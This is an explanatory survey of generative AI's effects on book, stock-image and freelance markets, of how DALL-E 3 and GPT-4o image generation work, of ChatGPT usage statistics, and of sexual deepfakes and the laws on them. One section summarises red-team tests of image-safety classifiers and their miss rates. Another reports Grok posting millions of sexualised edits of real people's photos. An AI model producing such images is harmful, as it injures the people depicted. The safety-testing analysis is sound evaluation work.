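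In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to daily sales records from a large publisher. None of the books disclosed any use of AI.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
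|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with a lot of AI text sold less than the others on average, but some did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. By the second quarter of 2026, such books made up about 20% of the sample's sales, up from almost nothing in early 2023. Of 385 authors who kept releasing them, 287 published more books per month than they had before.

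Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample starts with books from January 2023, so its catalogue had to grow. Even with the same number of releases every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large by early 2026, and many of the older books would have been selling only a few copies.

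Their comparison of each book's first 90 days on sale, including advance orders, avoids this problem. Average revenue was lower for 2025 books than for 2023 books in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books without any AI text. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue for these books rose by 35%, and where AI text had arrived latest and was least common. This fits the idea that generated books take sales from human authors. But revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell, and readers' tastes could have shifted between genres for other reasons.

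Reimers and Waldfogel's result for established authors doesn't contradict this, because a novelist can write as many books as before but earn less from each. The sales figures are the kind of evidence Judge Chhabria had found missing in the case against Meta, though they don't show how much of the loss came from training models on copyrighted books.

### Artists who began using generators

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee compared artists who adopted image generators with others who did not, using over four million works by more than 50,000 users of an online art platform. Adopters posted twice as many works in the first month and then settled at about 25% more than before, according to Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*. Over time, viewers also became up to 50% more likely to mark adopters' works as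 favourites.

The adopters' most original works became more original in subject matter, while their average work became less so. For example, an artist who used to post four pictures a month, one of them unusual, might now post ten, two of them unusual. People browsing the platform would see twice as many unusual pictures, but would have to look through more ordinary ones to find them. Artists who explored new ideas with the generator received better ratings, so the tool did not make everyone equally successful.

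*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025), by Zhou, Lee and a third researcher, compared artists who adopted generative AI with similar artists who did not. It found that a smaller share of adopters' works was novel, but that adopters still added more novel works because they produced more overall. The open release of Stable Diffusion widened the group of people who contributed novel works.

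People shared pictures on this platform and marked their favourites. Marking a favourite is free, so it is a weak guide to what people would pay for.

### Stock pictures with and without AI

Stock-image websites sell ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 one of the largest began to accept generated pictures, provided that sellers labelled them. It kept them out of some of its markets, such as pictures that involve brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this rule to isolate the effect of AI with a method called difference-in-differences:

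effect = (change where AI was allowed) − (change where it was not)

If sales rose from 100 to 150 a month in the first group and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect would be 50 minus 10, or 40 sales a month. Subtracting the second group's increase removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in demand for pictures. The method works only if sales in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

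Where the website allowed AI, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of new pictures by 78%. But 23% of the artists who did not use AI left, and they were producing about 800 fewer pictures a month by the end. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of pictures made without AI fell substantially. Buyers evidently treated generated pictures as substitutes for those made without AI.

Buyers gained, since the variety of pictures rose by about 30% and their estimated quality by about 2%. Sellers gained less, because each picture was less likely to sell. The website sets one price for everything, so photographers could not charge less to compete, or charge more for a picture made with a camera. In small, specialised markets, AI pictures almost completely replaced human-made ones. Human artists kept more of the market for pictures of people, where the website requires the consent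 of the person shown.

Some photographers may have moved their work from the markets that allowed AI to those that did not, which would make the difference between the two groups of markets look larger than the real loss. The website also offered its own image generator, so it was not a neutral host.

### Cheaper anime, more commissions

A Chinese study seems to suggest the opposite. On October 6, 2022, hackers leaked an anime image generator that the company NovelAI had built on Stable Diffusion. It spread quickly in China, where artists had previously had little access to such tools. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used 197,068 records from a leading Chinese website, dated January 2022 to February 2023. It compared commissions for anime characters with commissions for wallpaper, which the leaked model could not make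 well.

They report that the average price of an anime commission fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because those changes in price and orders would have reduced revenue by about 20%. The figures would be consistent with changes in logarithms, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. That would mean prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

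Zhang and colleagues found that revenue grew. The new orders were mostly for cheap pictures for personal use, such as portraits of the buyer's own character, while commercial orders hardly changed. Artists who had joined before the leak received 97% of the orders placed after it. These findings suggest that many people had wanted a commissioned picture but could not afford one.

The results differ from Goldberg and Lam's partly because the markets are different. A client on the Chinese website hires an artist, who can use the generator to work faster, while someone who needs a stock picture of a petrol pump can take any picture that fits, including a generated one. The Chinese data also end less than five months after the leak, when many clients may not yet have learned to make the pictures themselves.

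### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance websites can show the effects of a new technology early, because a client who needs a product description can decide not to hire anyone this time. Most employment contracts change slowly, and most jobs combine many tasks, as economists who studied freelance websites explained for Brookings.

For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a freelance job website, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and illustrators had similar losses after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. The average freelancer in the data made about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% drop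 is around $10 a month.

Good past reviews and high earnings did not protect freelancers, and the best may even have lost more. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, reports an extra 1.7% loss of monthly income for every 1% of higher past earnings. That figure can't be right as stated, because someone who had earned 60% more would lose all their monthly income. The paper itself calls the evidence on top freelancers suggestive.

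Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found much larger effects. They counted 1.4 million job posts on a leading freelance website from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% compared with posts for jobs that require more manual work. Posts for image-making jobs fell by 17% after the image generators appeared. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for each.

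Much of the gap between 2% and 21% probably comes from what the researchers counted. Hui and colleagues included only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had quit and closed an account. They also could not see work outside Upwork. Demirci and colleagues counted posts, including any that would never have led to a job. The two teams also used different occupations as the comparison group for writers.

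The studies also disagree about programmers. *AI and Jobs* (2023) reports losses in writing and translation but gains in software development and project management, and explains the difference with an "inflection point". While a program's drafts are useful but flawed, a translator can correct them and finish more work in a day. Once the drafts are good enough for clients to use directly, each further improvement takes work away from the translator. By this reasoning, the gains programmers made in 2023 may not have lasted, since coding models have improved a great deal.

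*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cautions against applying such results to the whole labour market. Freelance websites cover a small part of it and mostly leave out work that people do in teams or companies.

### Creative employment in 2026

Data on artists in general show no such losses in pay. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; journal version 2026) used payroll statistics and household surveys, which include the self-employed, to compare artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. After late 2022, pay in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. The results for employment were unclear, with some estimates showing slower growth. Working hours changed more than pay did, perhaps because artists were making more drafts and trying more ideas.

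This doesn't rule out serious losses for some groups. The ranking of occupations is based on language models, so it may understate the pressure that image generators put on illustrators. Averages for an occupation also leave out people who have left it for another. If a magazine kept its staff designer on the same salary but stopped commissioning outside illustrators, the change would show up on a freelance website long before it affected average pay.

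*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used generative AI, and seven of the 11 said it was replacing work. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days and now took AI 15 minutes at most. The sample is far too small to measure job losses, but the interviews show why people use a tool they expect to take work from them. A freelancer who takes three days to make a logo won't get the order if competitors deliver one the same afternoon.

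### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union that negotiates for film and television writers in the United States, went on strike on May 2, 2023, for 148 days. Pay from streaming services and the size of writing teams were at least as important to the strike as generative AI, though Goldberg and Lam describe it as largely a protest against AI.

Under the new contract, AI can't count as a writer, and text it generates can't count as the original material a script is based on. This protects writers' pay as well as their credit, because otherwise a studio could generate a rough story and hire someone to rewrite it for less than the price of an original script. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them comes from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't force them to.

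The contract did not ban studios from using AI, and the only job numbers it guaranteed were new minimums for some television writing teams. The two sides did not agree on whether studios could train models on the writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to argue later that studios could not.

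## From October 2023: images inside chat assistants, and who uses them

In October 2023, OpenAI added its image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. Users could tell ChatGPT what they wanted and it would write the prompt, so they no longer had to learn how to write prompts for an image generator. Since March 2025, OpenAI's GPT models have also generated the images.

### Longer captions for DALL-E 3

DALL-E 2 often put the colours on the wrong cubes when given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Its developers suspected that the CLIP embedding was the cause. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, examined the training captions. People who caption pictures online seldom mention where objects are, how many there are or what colour they are, so a generator can hardly learn what "on top of" means from their captions. Some captions don't describe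 the picture at all, such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a photograph of a bathtub.

OpenAI therefore trained a captioner, a language model that also receives the picture's CLIP embedding F(i). Training maximises

Σ log P(t_j | t_<j, F(i))

where t_j is the caption's token at position j. This is ordinary next-token training with a picture added. At first the captioner left out as many details as people do, so OpenAI fine-tuned it on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, the colours and any visible lettering. It then wrote new captions for the whole training collection. The bathtub's new caption mentions the wooden wall behind it, three hanging lights and a potted plant.

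To test the idea, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical generators. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95% short machine-written ones, and the third used 95% long machine-written ones. Each generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used CLIP to score how well these matched their captions. Both generators trained on machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the first against original captions, and much higher against long ones. OpenAI kept 5% of the original captions in DALL-E 3's training data because a generator may otherwise adapt to patterns in machine-written captions, such as always starting with "a", and then handle ordinary prompts badly. The CLIP scores are weak evidence on the cubes, since CLIP itself is poor at recording which cube is red.

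DALL-E 3 also uses techniques from OpenAI's rivals. It removes noise from a compressed picture, using the compression Rombach and colleagues developed for latent diffusion, and it processes the prompt with T5, the language model Google used in Imagen. OpenAI trained its own decoder to turn the compressed picture into pixels, which improved faces and lettering.

### ChatGPT rewrites the request

An image generator trained on long captions works best with long prompts, but most people type short ones, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand them. For example, GPT-4 expanded "a bird scaring a scarecrow" into a description of a large bird swooping down with a piercing call while a scarecrow in tattered clothes seemed to tremble, which made it clear who was scaring whom.

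On DrawBench, Google's set of difficult prompts, an AI judge found that DALL-E 3 followed 70.4% of the original prompts correctly, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2. With GPT-4's expanded prompts, the figures were 81.0% and 52.4%, so rewriting helped the new generator much more than the old one. The judge did no better than chance on some tasks, including counting, so Betker and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures. They reported these results as Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference d between two scores gives the expected share of wins:

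share preferring A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

DALL-E 3 led Midjourney 5.2 by 258 points for following the prompt, which means people should prefer it on that measure about 82% of the time. Its lead for style was only 43 points, which means they should prefer its style about 56% of the time. OpenAI wrote the 170 prompts for these two comparisons.

Even with the new captions, DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" because the captioner was too. It also added or dropped letters in words. Betker and colleagues suspected that the cause was again tokens, which hide a word's spelling.

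OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes other reasons for rewriting prompts. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded products in generic terms and added details about people. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI told ChatGPT to describe more varied people. This raised the score on OpenAI's own test of the rewritten prompts from 60.8 to 64.0. A further rewrite by GPT-4 would have raised it to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly because it would have made users wait longer. The rewriting sometimes added people to scenes when users hadn't asked for them. In later experiments, Baumann found that it could also add stereotypes.

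OpenAI also checked the finished pictures with a filter. If it found unwanted sexual content, the program ran the prompt again and used the filter during denoising to steer the new picture away from such content.

### Pictures from the language model

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with GPT-4o, a version of the model that wrote ChatGPT's text answers. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the company trained it on online pictures and text together, so that it learned how pictures relate to one another as well as to words. OpenAI (2025) calls it autoregressive, unlike DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model makes a picture piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did, but GPT-4o starts from the whole conversation, including any pictures in it, rather than from a caption. Google's Parti also worked piece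 by piece in 2022, though at lower quality, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*.

OpenAI did not publish the architecture, but the launch post has a sample picture of a woman at a whiteboard, and the prompt for it included the text she had written. Part of that text was the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", which suggests that a transformer produces a compressed picture and a diffusion model turns it into the final one.

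Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *GPT-ImgEval*. They trained a program to distinguish pictures made with a diffusion decoder from pictures made with an autoregressive one, and it consistently put GPT-4o's pictures in the diffusion group, which agrees with the whiteboard. The program may have been detecting something else, though, such as traces of enlargement, which Yan and colleagues also thought they saw.

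Using one model for text and pictures made editing much easier. At its launch, DALL-E 3 received only words from ChatGPT. If a user liked a drawing of a cat but wanted it to wear a hat, ChatGPT wrote a new prompt, and the next picture might show a different cat. GPT-4o can use the earlier picture directly. In OpenAI's example, a photographed cat gets a detective's hat and a monocle, then becomes a video game character and keeps its appearance through several more changes. The newsletter Interconnects adds that passing a rewritten prompt to a separate generator had caused mistakes, such as drawing an elephant when the user had asked for no elephants.

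OpenAI does not explain in detail why lettering improved. A likely reason is that GPT-4o had already learned to spell from writing text, whereas DALL-E 3 depended on a separate text network. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Its example was a grid of 16 objects, including a green square and an orange cat in a black baseball cap, which it labelled the best of five attempts. Other samples were the best of about 16 attempts. A picture could take up to a minute to generate.

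### The cubes again

The cube prompt requires a model to place objects correctly and give each the right colour. GenEval, a public test, measures these two skills separately. Yan and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o through ChatGPT's website and listed the results alongside those of older models.

| Model | Correct position | Correct colour on each object | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4% | 6% | 35% |
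| DALL-E 2 | 10% | 19% | 49% |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 45% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 34% | 47% | 73% |
| Janus-Pro | 79% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 61% | 85% |

If mistakes in position and colour were independent, DALL-E 2 would get both right about 2% of the time, DALL-E 3 19% and GPT-4o 46%. These figures are only a rough guide to the cube prompt, but they show how much the models had improved in three years and how often GPT-4o might still fail. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, beat GPT-4o on both skills. Both models are autoregressive, but that approach doesn't guarantee good results, since several other autoregressive models in the comparison did badly.

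On a test of editing images by instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.929, while the best model from before 2025 scored 0.572. It could, for example, replace a cat's reflection in a mirror with a tiger in the same pose. But another AI model did the scoring, and Yan and colleagues warned that this scorer could miss changes in a picture's size or colour tone, which GPT-4o often made by accident. GPT-4o also had trouble with crowded scenes and with lettering in languages other than English.

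### The Studio Ghibli pictures

Within days of the launch, social media filled with family photographs that GPT-4o had redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Princess Mononoke*. More than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures in the first week, about 25 times as many as DALL-E 2 made per week in November 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's graphics processors were "melting", and OpenAI delayed the feature for free users and limited its use.

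Many commentators recalled that Studio Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, had expressed disgust at AI art years earlier. The animator Alex Hirsch criticised Altman for profiting from the studio's work, though copyright usually doesn't protect a style. The White House mocked a migrant by posting a Ghibli-style picture of her crying as an officer handcuffed her.

The episode also showed that the new generator was good for restyling personal photographs. Most of these users already had a photograph they cared about and needed only the prompt "make this look like a Ghibli film". In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), an editor described similar everyday uses, including football cards for a son's team and colouring pages for parties. Friends who worked as artists had objected that they now competed with systems trained partly on unpaid creative work. OpenAI's head of image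 products, Adele Li, told Axios that she wanted ChatGPT's pictures to stop having a recognisable look.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its filters

OpenAI released its next image model, GPT Image 1.5, in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), it made pictures up to four times faster and was better at preserving the parts of a picture that the user hadn't asked it to change. It also corrected GPT-4o's tendency to crop posters too tightly and tint pictures yellow, but it was worse at some art styles.

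ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed on April 21, 2026, with a "thinking" mode that can plan a picture, search the web for facts and make several pictures from one prompt. A user could ask for a poster of a town's weekend events without looking them up first. Within 12 hours, the model was 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 on Image Arena, a website where people choose between pictures from competing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* calls this the largest lead the site had recorded. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means people would prefer the new model's picture to Nano Banana 2's about 80% of the time.

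More realistic pictures can also make more convincing fakes. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes the checks meant to prevent this. A classifier reads each request and can refuse it before the generator starts. A second AI model examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and then the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. An AI grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

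| Result of the test | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the checks | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by the checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the check on pictures caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures, and the check on prompts caught another 60. Thinking mode more often turned a bad request into a harmless picture, so the checks had less to catch. But they missed one in eight of the forbidden pictures it did make, compared with one in 25 in standard mode, perhaps because these pictures were harder to recognise. OpenAI's summary figures, 99.1% and 99.2% safe, include pictures that never broke the rules and leave out any violations the grader missed. Since the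 prompts were deliberately bad, none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

OpenAI also asked Images 2.0 for infographics on making dangerous biological substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a beginner. The company now checks all requests and pictures for such content. It tested the next version by having the model write its reasoning and answers to biology and hacking questions inside a picture, then grading the answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields.

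Version 2.5, from September 2026, added a tool that turns a user's rough sketch into a finished picture. Its checks let through 1.1% to 1.4% of adversarial requests, depending on the model, compared with 1.6% for version 2.0 in the same test. The difference could be due to chance. OpenAI says the training data came from the public internet, business partners, users and its own trainers, but it does not list the sources or give the model's size. Version 2.6 arrived on November 4 and can make short animations. By then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were creating 4 billion images a week with the company's models, up from just over 3 billion in September.

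In March 2025 OpenAI kept DALL-E available on a separate page in ChatGPT for people who preferred it, but on May 12, 2026, it removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API. OpenAI had never released their weights, as with GPT-3.5, so researchers can no longer rerun tests such as Baumann's on DALL-E 3.

### What people use ChatGPT for

ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to its records. A language model sorted the messages by subject, so no researcher read them. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and writing was the most common use at work.

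About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate the user's own text. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, concludes that ChatGPT is more an editor than an author and treats the idea that AI is replacing human creativity as a myth. These conclusions go further than the evidence. A request to "make this more professional" counts as editing even if ChatGPT replaces every sentence. And if writing made up about a quarter of 2.5 billion daily messages, the remaining third amounted to roughly 200 million requests a day for new text. ChatGPT use is also weak evidence of what publishers and clients buy.

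OpenAI has published newer figures. For each month from July 2024 to September 2026, it had a model classify a million messages from adults with personal accounts. Rijo (2026) analysed the figures in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
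| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

People's use of ChatGPT for writing grew, but its share fell because other uses grew faster. The number of writing requests would have fallen only if total use had grown by less than 59% (34.1 / 21.4 = 1.59), and weekly users alone increased from about 200 million in August 2024 to 700 million in July 2025.

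OpenAI's categories also hide some creative work. A request for story ideas counts as "practical guidance", while "writing" includes translations and summaries. "Media" includes questions about uploaded pictures, so not all of the 8.8% were requests for new pictures. Still, the increase is large, and it fits the change from a generator that needed careful prompts to one that could work from a family photograph.

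People in younger and poorer populations use ChatGPT somewhat differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 55% to 64% of conversations were personal, and that health was a leading subject in all four countries. Creative writing was prominent in Nigeria, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. Writing was the largest use at work in every country, at 28% to 42% of work conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) put that share at 38%, close to OpenAI's worldwide figure of 40%. The Australian data come from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access, so those users may not be typical either. The agreement on work is reassuring because the samples are so different.

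### What the records leave out

OpenAI's data cover only personal accounts. They also exclude the programming agent Codex, anyone who has deleted an account or refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and people under 18, including the pupils whose essays worried schools from the start. If a company buys accounts for its staff, their reports and emails disappear from the sample, so some of the decline in work, writing and programming may come from people changing accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

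Gender is also a guess, based on first names that belong to one sex in more than 95% of cases. The gender comparison excludes people with other names. Ages are self-reported. The files don't cover Gemini, Claude, Midjourney or the open models that people run themselves.

Independent surveys fill some of these gaps because they also reach people who use other products or none. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. The share was 58% among those under 30 and 10% among those 65 and over. It was 52% among people with a postgraduate degree and 18% among those with a high school education or less. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, and the OECD reported a little over a third across its mostly rich member countries.

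These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 10% of the world's adults, because Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, while OpenAI counted weekly users. Surveys also rely on memory, and people may not notice that a word processor or search engine has used AI. Surveys are more useful than OpenAI's records for finding out who does not use AI, but the records show more about what users do with it.

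### Who remains without access

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Faster growth from a low start can still leave a wider gap in use. For example, if use rises from 1% to 5% of adults in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, the gap widens from 19 to 35 percentage points, even though use grew fivefold in the first country and only doubled in the second.

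Many people can't use a free chatbot because they are not online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In low-income countries 23% of people used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones. Within Europe, 48% of people in Denmark used generative AI but only 18% in Romania, according to Eurostat's survey.

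In some countries the obstacle is political or legal. In early 2026 OpenAI listed seven countries where it did not operate: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. People in China have capable models of their own, several of them free to download. A Cuban illustrator has fewer alternatives, because running an open model requires a good graphics card or a connection to a computer that has one.

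Judging by users' names, women now send slightly more than half of ChatGPT's messages worldwide. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali as the countries where men's majority is largest. Women are well ahead in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, the only ones OpenAI compared, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained the most in relative terms since 2023. Some features still work poorly in languages that ChatGPT can chat in. At the end of 2025, GPT Image 1.5 still made mistakes with Arabic, Hebrew and Chinese lettering, so a shopkeeper in Cairo could discuss a poster with ChatGPT in Arabic and then get one with misspelled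 text.

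## From 2024: sexual and political fakes, and the rules on misuse and labelling

Image generators can harm people who have never used one. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate can turn it into a sexual fake, and a campaign can make an opponent appear to say something they never said. Lawmakers have banned some fakes and required labels on the rest.

### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, included photographs of child sexual abuse. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse material, so they never had to look at it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering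 AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which 1,008 were working links to material the researchers classed as abuse or probable abuse.

LAION withdrew the collection on December 19. It had filtered the pictures before publication but missed these. LAION (2024) complained that it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before Stanford published them. The complaint is reasonable, since LAION would have withdrawn the links sooner if it had been warned earlier.

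LAION released a cleaned version on August 30, 2024. It had compared its list with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection groups and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. But fingerprints only match pictures that someone has already found and reported, so the collection may contain others.

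Cleaning the list did not change the models people had already trained on it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Stanford recommended that distributors stop offering those models where feasible, and that Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face. By then people had been downloading version 1.5 for nearly two years. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's improvements but still wanted the older models withdrawn.

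### How many people are affected

"Nudification" apps and websites turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such sites in September 2023. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that, three years later, the ten most popular had more than 38 million visits in a month, 6.3 million of them from the European Union. The first figure counts visitors and the second counts visits, which can include several by the same person, so the two don't give a growth rate, but the sites still have a large market.

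Surveys give the best idea of the number of victims. In 2024 the child safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said someone had made a sexual fake of them. In early 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the previous year. Both figures may well be too low, because they include only victims who knew about the pictures and were willing to tell an interviewer.

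Reports to the authorities are harder to interpret. NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, received 4,700 that involved generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material it had collected for training its models. Those reports are better evidence of what is on the web than of how many fakes people made. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose analysts examine the material they count, identified 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

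### Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results as public replies, which the people in the photographs could also see.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated for The New York Times that at least 1.8 million of Grok's pictures, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate was higher, at about 3 million, or 65%, partly because it also counted sexualised images of men and children.

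The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok made in 11 days and scaled up the result, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It also estimated that 23,000 pictures showed children, which is 0.5% of the total, or about 100 pictures in the sample. With so few, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. The Center did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million may include pictures of invented people and sexualized pictures that users made of themselves.

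AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 pictures, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the pictures seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger, though another AI model estimated the ages and not all of these pictures were sexual.

Several countries blocked Grok, according to SpaceDaily, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in pictures. Because Grok was a hosted service, its owner could have stopped the pictures on the first day. Nobody could have stopped people from making them with an open model, but the model wouldn't have posted the results under the victim's own photograph, as Grok did.

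### Whom the American and European laws bind

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It expressly includes fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

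The EU's ban on AI nudification tools applies from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering an AI system in the EU that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical changes, if the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. A general chatbot like Grok would fall under the second category.

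| Who | Take It Down Act (US) | Nudification ban (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or seller of the tool | Not covered | May not offer it |
| Someone who uses the tool | Only if they publish the picture or threaten to | Covered, but not for private use |
| Someone who publishes the picture | Commits a crime | Left to national criminal law |
| Platform that hosts the picture | Must remove it within 48 hours | Left to a separate law on online services |

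The table shows a gap in both American and European law. An American company can sell a nudification app without breaking the Take It Down Act, although other laws may apply, particularly where children are involved. The EU AI Act's rules for users do not cover purely personal activity, so a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to make publishing such fakes a crime, but gives them until June 2027.

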